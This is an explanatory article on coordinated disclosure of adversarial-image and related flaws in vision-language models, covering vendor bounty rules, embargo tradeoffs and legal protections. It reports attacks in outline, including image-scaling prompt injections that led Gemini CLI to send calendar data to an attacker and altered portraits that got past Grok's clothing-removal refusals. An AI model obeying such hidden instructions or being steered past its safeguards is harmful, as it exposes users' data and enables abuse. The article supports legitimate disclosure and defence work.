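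Researchers may find it difficult to show that an adversarial image reliably fools a vision-language model. Google describes adversarial inputs as ones that give a "deterministic" wrong output, and Microsoft requires consistent errors. The same image may produce the false answer only three times out of five, which is enough to mislead many people, but a vendor could reject the report because the result isn't consistent. Piao and colleagues found that poor reproducibility is already a common reason for excluding AI-related flaws, citing Meta as an example.

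They also quote policies from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, though none specifically about adversarial images. Amazon describes problems such as hallucinations as a matter of responsible AI use with "no clear application security impact". OpenAI excludes some problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". Both reasons could apply to a false caption, and OpenAI's could apply to nearly any adversarial image. Anthropic says it seeks reports of safety concerns about its Claude models. A picture that leads Claude to give dangerous medical advice would seem to be such a concern, but Anthropic might not classify it as a security vulnerability or pay a bounty for it.

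### Whether real attackers use altered images

Vendors would have more reason to change these rules if criminals were known to use adversarial images. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers have assumed too much in favour of hypothetical attackers. Many papers assume unlimited access to a model and ignore the security measures around it, while reviewers expect a defence to be almost perfect.

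An investigation of a deployed phishing-page detector found a small number of pages designed to fool it, but none used a published adversarial attack. Their makers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, which requires no surrogate model or gradient estimate.

Eykholt and colleagues also describe four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Only one involved criminals. In 2018, two fraudsters in China used high-definition photographs and a deepfake app to create lifelike images of people's faces, then used a modified phone to feed these to a face recognition system in place of the camera's picture. This let them create false identities for a shell company, which issued fake tax invoices. Eykholt and colleagues count this as a real case of evading a model, but consider it closer to brute force than to a typical adversarial attack.

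The other three cases came from researchers. One group found that a misconfigured server had exposed the source code and credentials of Clearview AI, a face recognition company. Another group trained a surrogate for Proofpoint's spam filter, using model scores that the email security company included in message headers. Researchers at Kaspersky attacked their own company's malware detector. None of the four cases involved a slightly altered photograph sent to a labelling or captioning service.

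Spring and colleagues explain that an attacker who can change a file at all can usually change it as much as they like, and so might not bother with faint changes. A strict perturbation budget is therefore often a mathematical convenience for researchers rather than a limit that attackers face. This applies well to moderation, where visibly damaged pictures got past the services in the 2019 tests.

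The evidence from phishing is less informative about photographs in general. Someone who makes a web page can misspell words, but a picture of a mushroom has no words to misspell. Investigators can also spot blurring and cropping far more easily than a change designed to escape notice. If a faintly altered picture fooled a captioning service, the platform would have little reason to examine it. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that such attacks are uncommon, but is only weak evidence of how uncommon.

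Eykholt and colleagues also argue that attackers reveal themselves by sending many similar queries. In their simulation on small images, a black-box attack averaged 63 queries against an ordinary model. They acknowledge that watching for similar queries doesn't help against an attacker who already has a finished adversarial image. The success of transfer attacks on commercial vision-language models has weakened their argument since 2024.

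Zhang and colleagues accept much of the criticism of earlier research, including that adversarial examples long remained mostly a curiosity with few practical consequences, and that stickers or unusual pictures often fool a model just as well. But they argue that people now treat vision-language models as authorities. For example, xAI has built Grok into the social network X, where users ask it to check pictures that other people have posted. A visible alteration would warn those users that something was wrong, so the deception depends on the faintness that critics regarded as an academic restriction.

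They distinguish two kinds of trust that an attacker can exploit. People may believe a model's statements, or a platform may assume that a picture is acceptable because the model processes it. Their reply to the critics is persuasive for false statements but less so for moderation, where a cruder method often works. It also relies on their own demonstrations rather than documented attacks by others.

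If they are right, bug bounties have their priorities backwards. Google's criteria clearly cover evading a security control, which attackers can do with simpler tricks. The criteria leave it unclear whether a false description qualifies, although faint changes to an image matter most in that case. Piao and colleagues found a broader mismatch when they compared company policies with a public database of AI incidents. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, while most of the recorded incidents, whatever their cause, concerned the safety of the content that AI systems produced.

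## Telling vendors before publication

People who find a way to make a vision service misread images usually want to publish it, but publication also informs those who would misuse it. Security researchers handle this conflict through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the two agree on when to make the flaw public. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trace the practice back three decades in software security and consider AI flaw reporting to be decades behind.

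### The usual routine

The finder first sends a private report to an address or web form the vendor provides for this. The report describes what goes wrong, which product and version are affected, and how to reproduce the fault. The vendor acknowledges the report, and its engineers try to do so. If they can't, or decide that the behaviour isn't a vulnerability, they should tell the finder why. Otherwise they judge how serious it is and prepare a fix or a mitigation. They then agree with the finder on a date, normally soon after the fix is ready, when the vendor will warn its customers and the finder will publish the details. Until then the finder keeps the details private under an embargo.

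Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing warnings, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither sets a deadline for publication. The usual 90 days comes mainly from the practice of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Project Zero publishes a flaw after 90 days if the vendor hasn't fixed it. If the vendor fixes it within that time, the team normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. CERT/CC, the coordination centre that called adversarial examples a vulnerability in 2020, normally allows 45 days.

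Without a deadline, a vendor could block publication indefinitely by not replying. The pressure of a deadline seems to work, since Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of patches. If a vendor denies that the finding is a vulnerability, the finder is usually free to publish, because the vendor then has little ground for asking anyone to keep quiet about it.

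### One weakness, many vendors

This routine works best with one finder and one vendor, but a single altered picture can fool models from several companies. The photograph of Roaccutane that passed for a prenatal supplement misled five of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, and those five came from different developers. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models plausibly have the same flaw. The finder therefore has to contact each company separately.

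Many AI vendors have no route for reporting flaws, as Piao and colleagues found, and many researchers don't know about the routes that do exist. Several researchers came to Longpre and colleagues with flaws that affected more than one developer, mainly asking where to report them. Longpre's group then compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The table shows six of them as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

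| Reporting channel | What it covers | Required fields | Accepts anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security form | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | yes | yes |
| Google, AI reward programme | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | no | yes |
| OpenAI, security form | vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | no | yes |
| OpenAI, content form | safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | no | no |
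| CERT/CC | vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | yes | yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | incidents in any system | 15 | no | no |

It can be hard to tell which of OpenAI's two forms to use. When an altered picture makes a model give dangerous medical advice, the person who altered it sees a vulnerability, while someone reading the answer sees a content problem. Choosing the form that allows no public disclosure may also affect the paper's publication.

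Agreeing on a date becomes harder with each additional vendor. Suppose that six companies each have an 80% chance of being ready within 90 days, and that their chances are independent. The chance that all six are ready is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. The finder then has to choose between waiting for the slowest company and publishing while some of the others are unprepared. More companies also means more people who could leak the finding. If each of the six has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%.

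CERT/CC coordinates software cases of this kind. The Vultron protocol, a formal model, describes how multiple parties can move through the stages of a disclosure together. Longpre and colleagues think that AI researchers underuse such organisations and are less familiar with them than software security experts are.

### Models that change while the report waits

A vendor can't handle a report properly until it has reproduced the fault, which is difficult with a hosted model. The vendor may replace the model without telling its customers, who often can't see which version answered them. The adversarial image may therefore no longer fool the model by the time an engineer opens the report.

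Labsix's photograph of skiers stopped fooling Google's service, but Juuti and colleagues could still make new pictures that did. An engineer who closes a case because the latest model gets the reported picture right has therefore not checked whether the same attack can produce new pictures that fool it.

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to investigate a report, they need to know which model, version and mode the finder used, how the finder reached it, and where the finder was, since local laws can matter. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but either omit the other details or leave them to a free-text box. For an adversarial image, the date of each query, the unaltered original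 and the answers from repeated attempts would also help.

A trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 tested a more demanding kind of report. Participants received documents stating the model's purpose and what was in scope, then had to support each claimed flaw with statistically valid evidence. An independent panel settled disputes between participants and the model's developer. Longpre and colleagues regard the event as proof that such a process can work on a large scale. The process would suit reports about altered images well, because a single wrong answer from a model may be an accident. But it requires more queries and work from the finder than an ordinary bug report, and a panel with time to judge each case.

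### When there is nothing to patch

In ordinary software, an update usually closes a particular hole, and the vendor can say which version is safe. Longpre and colleagues point out that machine-learning models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states. If retraining cuts an attack's success rate from 80% to 40%, customers are safer but still exposed, so the researchers and the vendor cannot tie the publication date to a fix.

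Telling the vendor privately can still be useful. The vendor might block the reported images, warn customers who rely on the service for moderation, or have the model describe a medicine before giving advice about it.

Vendors can sometimes stop an attack without making their model more robust, as an experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. After users made Grok generate millions of sexualised fake pictures in late 2025, most of them of women, X tightened its rules for editing photographs of women. The researchers found that Grok's image model still accepted all their requests to remove clothing from pictures of men, but refused all the same requests for women. When they altered computer-generated portraits of women so that the model would mistake them for men, it accepted 81 of 100 requests. xAI could have stopped this version of the attack by applying the stricter rule to everyone, because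 an attacker would then gain nothing by passing a woman off as a man.

### What vendors did with three reports

The three cases below involved large AI companies in 2025 and 2026 and differ mainly in how much the vendor had to repair.

The simplest case began when the security company Tracebit found that Gemini CLI, Google's tool for using Gemini from a command line, could run commands that sent out a user's data without showing the commands in its output. Tracebit reported this through Google's bug-reporting programme on 27 June 2025, and Google released a fixed version 28 days later, on 25 July, according to SC Media. The two still disagreed about how well the tool protected users. Google stressed that it offers sandboxes, which separate the tool from the rest of the computer, and shows a permanent red warning to anyone working without one. Tracebit noted that working without one was the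 default. This disagreement didn't delay the disclosure, because Google had a program to fix and could name the version that contained the fix.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a case with a less clear outcome. Many AI products shrink large pictures before giving them to a model. Trail of Bits made pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once shrunk. This is a prompt injection, not an adversarial example, but the deception is similar because the model receives a different picture from the one the user sees. In the company's demonstration, Gemini CLI followed the hidden instructions and sent data from a user's Google Calendar to an attacker.

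The attack also worked on Gemini's website and API, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Trail of Bits published its findings in a post on 21 August 2025 and includes the work in its list of disclosures for that year, under Gemini, Vertex AI and Genspark. Neither the post nor the list gives the date Trail of Bits told the vendors or the vendors' replies.

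The only account of Google's position is secondhand. AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a machine-written digest for investors, reports that Google acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a vulnerability in its default, secure configuration, because the user first has to override safety settings. Such a digest is weak evidence of what Google said. If it is right, Google and Trail of Bits were referring to different defaults. Trail of Bits had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that links applications, using the default settings for that connection, which let the tool act without asking the user. A person who followed the standard setup would have been exposed, even though Gemini CLI itself requires confirmation by default.

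That reply applies better to the theft of the calendar data than to the hidden text. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture while the model received a shrunken one, whatever permissions the user had granted. Trail of Bits recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users exactly what the model receives, and asking for confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. A vendor could make all of these changes without retraining a model.

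The third case concerns adversarial images in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI through its public security channel on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, about a month less than the usual 90 days. xAI did not respond. A longer delay would have done little good if nobody at xAI was handling the report.

xAI may have ignored the report, sent it to a team that didn't consider it a security matter, or changed something without saying so. Its silence doesn't show that Grok was still vulnerable when the paper appeared, or how other companies would have reacted.

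Their disclosure statement names only xAI, although they also tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, as well as two commercial nudity-detection services. They say they chose xAI because Grok on X was the most prominent product affected. This priority is reasonable, since a picture that one person posts on X can mislead everyone who reads Grok's answer. But the medical example also worked on ChatGPT, and a seller could have used the altered product photographs against several companies' assistants.

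Disclosure statements in papers are an incomplete record of which companies researchers notified, because they may write to a company without mentioning it in the paper. They may have given notice even if the paper doesn't name the company or has no disclosure statement.

A report can also go stale quickly. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, two days after the message to xAI, and Google introduced Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February. Both models appear in the paper's experiments. If the researchers had also written to Anthropic and Google on 3 February, their reports would have described models that the companies were about to replace.

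### Whether an embargo helps

An embargo protects people if the vendor uses the time. Suppose that publishing an attack causes extra harm of b a day until the vendor fixes the flaw, and that a fix takes M days. Waiting has a cost as well, because some attackers may already know the method, and users who haven't heard of it can't protect themselves. Call that cost w a day. Holding back until the fix is ready then saves

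(b − w) × M,

which is a gain as long as b is larger than w. Once the fix is out, there is no reason to wait any longer.

If no fix is coming, the same reasoning implies that waiting D days reduces harm by (b − w) × D. If b is larger than w, the reduction keeps growing and the finder should never publish, while if b is smaller, waiting does harm from the first day. Neither case gives a reason to choose 60 or 90 days. A fixed embargo makes sense for adversarial images only if something useful can happen before it ends, such as the change to Grok's editing rules described above.

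Much then depends on how large b is. Zhang and colleagues argue that the scientific and security benefits of publication outweigh the risks of keeping quiet, that the weaknesses probably exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that defenders need openness to make progress. Their methods support the claim that b is small, since the attack was old and others had already shown that such attacks work on commercial models. OpenAI and Google would have learned little from a private letter saying that altered pictures can fool their models.

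But attackers don't necessarily use every weakness that exists. Eykholt and colleagues had found hardly any criminals using published attacks of this kind. A criminal might learn less from the paper about the technique than about which deceptions work on which products, and how to choose a picture and a question so that an honest model misleads people. This information was the new part of the work. It was also the most useful part for a vendor, which might have known for years that its model was fallible without realising that its shopping assistant would recommend a watch made of sweets.

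Public warnings also help some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues want users to be more sceptical of AI descriptions of pictures. A sighted person who has read such a warning can look at the picture again, but a blind person often can't. Early publication therefore does less for the users who most depend on captions, and they would benefit more from a vendor quietly fixing the flaw.

An embargo can also harm the vendor's customers, who won't know about the problem unless the vendor tells them. A website that pays for image moderation can add human checks for suspicious uploads, but only if it knows that the automatic checks can fail in this way. Vendors' general warnings that their filters miss some pictures don't cover deliberate evasion.

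### Code, tools and finished pictures

Researchers also have to decide how much to publish. A description of an attack, its code, and a working adversarial image help different people in different ways.

Ilyas and colleagues released the full source code for their 2018 attacks, including the one they used against Google Cloud Vision. Some refinements are described only in the code, so no one could have repeated the work exactly from the paper alone. With the code, later researchers can run the original method under their own conditions instead of relying on an imperfect copy.

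The code also saves attackers the same effort, though it may help people with little training more than specialists, who could rebuild the attack from the description. The risk tends to shrink over time. By 2019, simpler attacks needed far fewer queries than the 2018 method, so attackers would have had little reason to choose the older code, but researchers still needed it for comparison.

Trail of Bits also released a free tool with its post for creating and examining pictures that change when a program shrinks them. A company can use the tool to test whether its own product would reveal hidden text, but an attacker can also use it to hide text in pictures. Trail of Bits wrote that the weakness extends far beyond the products named in the post. Whatever warning Google and Genspark had received did not help the makers of those other products, who therefore learned of the attack and the tool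 on the same day as everyone else.

Releasing the tool later would have given these companies some time, but they would have had to recognise from the description alone that their products were at risk. A tool makes that much easier to check. A working test also makes it harder for a vendor to dismiss a finding as theoretical.

A finished adversarial image is the easiest thing to misuse, because the person who posts it needs no skill. It is also the quickest proof that an attack works, as with labsix's skiers, which readers could test for themselves. Publishing those carried little danger, because a ski photograph labelled "dog" harms nobody. But a photograph of an acne medicine that makes assistants call the drug safe in pregnancy could be dangerous, and anyone could post it on a forum.

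Researchers could wait for the vendor's next model, confirm that the adversarial image no longer fools it, and then release the image. Others could then study it at less risk, but nobody could verify the original claim on the live service. Sharing the images privately with the vendor and with researchers who want to check the work avoids this problem, but someone must then decide who should get access.

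### Contracts and computer-misuse law

Researchers who test a service from outside are normally its customers, so the first rules that apply to them are in their contract with the vendor. Vendors' terms commonly forbid bypassing technical restrictions, including usage limits, and some also restrict security testing. A researcher who pays for each query and stays within the published limit breaks no rule about limits, but evading the limit is a breach even if the research is harmless. The vendor can respond without going to court by closing the account, which may end the experiment and leave the researcher unable to check whether a later fix works.

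The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute on computer misuse, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the Act, despite his improper reason, because he was entitled to use the database. The ruling helps researchers who use an ordinary customer account. If the vendor lets customers send pictures to its model, a customer who sends altered ones is using access the vendor has granted.

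A federal appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that breaching a website's terms is not enough by itself for liability under the Act, but it found the defendant liable for continuing to access the site after Facebook had expressly withdrawn permission. A researcher whose account the vendor has closed, or who has received a letter telling them to stop, is therefore in a much weaker position than one who has only breached the terms.

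The same Act covers people who send data to a computer in order to damage it. A test picture normally leaves the vendor's software and records unchanged, so this provision fits poorly. It would fit better if a researcher sent so many queries that the service became slow or unavailable to others. That is a good reason to respect rate limits even where exceeding them would have no other consequence.

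Since May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, meaning work that is meant to find or correct a security flaw and is done in a way that avoids harm. Whether this covers adversarial-image research depends on whether a model's susceptibility to such images counts as a security flaw. Researchers have a strong case if they are testing whether a moderation filter lets forbidden pictures through. For tests of caption accuracy, they may have to argue that inaccurate captions are a security matter. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it doesn't apply to state prosecutors or to other countries.

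Copyright law has a smaller role. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Longpre and colleagues note that exemptions from the US Copyright Office allow security researchers to do so in limited circumstances. A black-box tester usually breaks no lock, because the vendor's own interface returns the answers. Section 1201 is more relevant to someone who extracts a model from an app to use as a surrogate.

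Researchers asked for a wider exemption from section 1201 to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour, but the Librarian of Congress declined to grant it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles the researchers described came mainly from the companies' control over online accounts, and that an exemption couldn't remove those obstacles.

### What safe harbour covers

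A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to act against good-faith research that follows its rules. Longpre and colleagues call such protection essential. The OECD and the EU also encourage legal immunity for researchers who work within authorised disclosure schemes.

A company that offers safe harbour can waive its own claims against a researcher, but it can't bind a prosecutor or another business whose product the test also touches. Image tests often involve other businesses, because an app may send its users' pictures to a second company's model, and a transfer attack may involve half a dozen vendors with different rules. Protection also tends to depend on staying within the programme's scope. If a bounty excludes content-related issues, a researcher who studies false captions can't be sure that its safe harbour applies. Some programmes are closed to most people. According to Longpre and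 colleagues, Anthropic's model safety bounty was still invitation-only.

Anonymous reporting can reduce a finder's risk of being sued, but only 3 of the 12 systems surveyed allowed it. A vendor that can't reach the finder also can't ask questions or agree on a publication date. Academic researchers gain little from it, because their names will appear on the paper.

No such promise covers sexual images of children. In many places, possessing them is a crime whatever the reason. A researcher therefore can't collect them to test a moderation filter, the way Li and colleagues collected other kinds of pornographic pictures, and may break the law even by attaching one to a report. Of the 12 reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, gave reporters guidance on this.

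### One report for several companies

Longpre and colleagues built their own reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to make multi-vendor reports easier. It follows a 2025 proposal from some of the same researchers that reporting schemes accept every kind of flaw, not only security vulnerabilities. Their definition of a flaw resembles CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability but also covers policies on safety and other undesirable effects. A false caption read to a blind user would qualify, so the finder wouldn't first have to settle whether it is a vulnerability.

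The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions follow. For an adversarial image found in a laboratory, the answers would be no, yes and no, and the next questions would be about malicious use. Only 6 fields are compulsory, though a full report can have up to 30. Reporting the flaw separately through the security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would mean filling in 17 or 18 compulsory fields in total.

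The system then produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive it. The finder can choose who receives the report or just download it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy unless asked, because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. Some were security researchers who used early versions of a reporting form to report real flaws they had found. Their complaints included the lack of an "unknown" option on some questions. People testing cloud services need that option because customers often can't tell which version of a model they used.

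A shared form helps a finder notify vendors more than it helps them all reach agreement. Six companies can receive the same report on the same day and still give six different answers about whether it matters and when the finder may publish. The form could help with this by asking whether the finder has already gone public or soon will. Vendors and coordinators told the group that they urgently need to know this, yet only CERT/CC and Google asked for it in their forms.

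Easier reporting could also overwhelm vendors with weak reports, which AI has made easy to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer program, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of poor reports, many of them written with AI. Adversarial images could cause the same problem, because anyone can find a picture that a model gets wrong and call it an attack. The statistical evidence that participants had to supply at DEF CON would help vendors distinguish serious reports from accidental errors. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or quicker responses, and they expect small developers to find it harder to adopt than large ones.

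### European reporting duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to have a process for coordinated disclosure.

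These rules fit cloud vision services awkwardly. The Act covers online processing that a product needs to work, such as the captioning behind an app, but generally not an online service sold on its own. An image-labelling API might therefore be exempt while an app that depends on it is not, and the app's maker would have to report attacks on a model it can neither inspect nor repair. The final report is also designed for flaws that will eventually have a corrective measure, which for an adversarial image may be a filter or a warning rather than a cure.

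Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as a sign that governments are starting to demand incident reports. The article covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as incidents that lead to a death or seriously damage someone's health. Bad advice about a medicine might cause such harm, but a general assistant isn't necessarily a high-risk system under the Act. FLARE-AI doesn't prepare reports in the form European regulators require, although some organisations that receive its reports can forward them.

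Both duties apply only once an active attack or serious harm has occurred outside the laboratory, so even a successful private demonstration by a researcher triggers neither.
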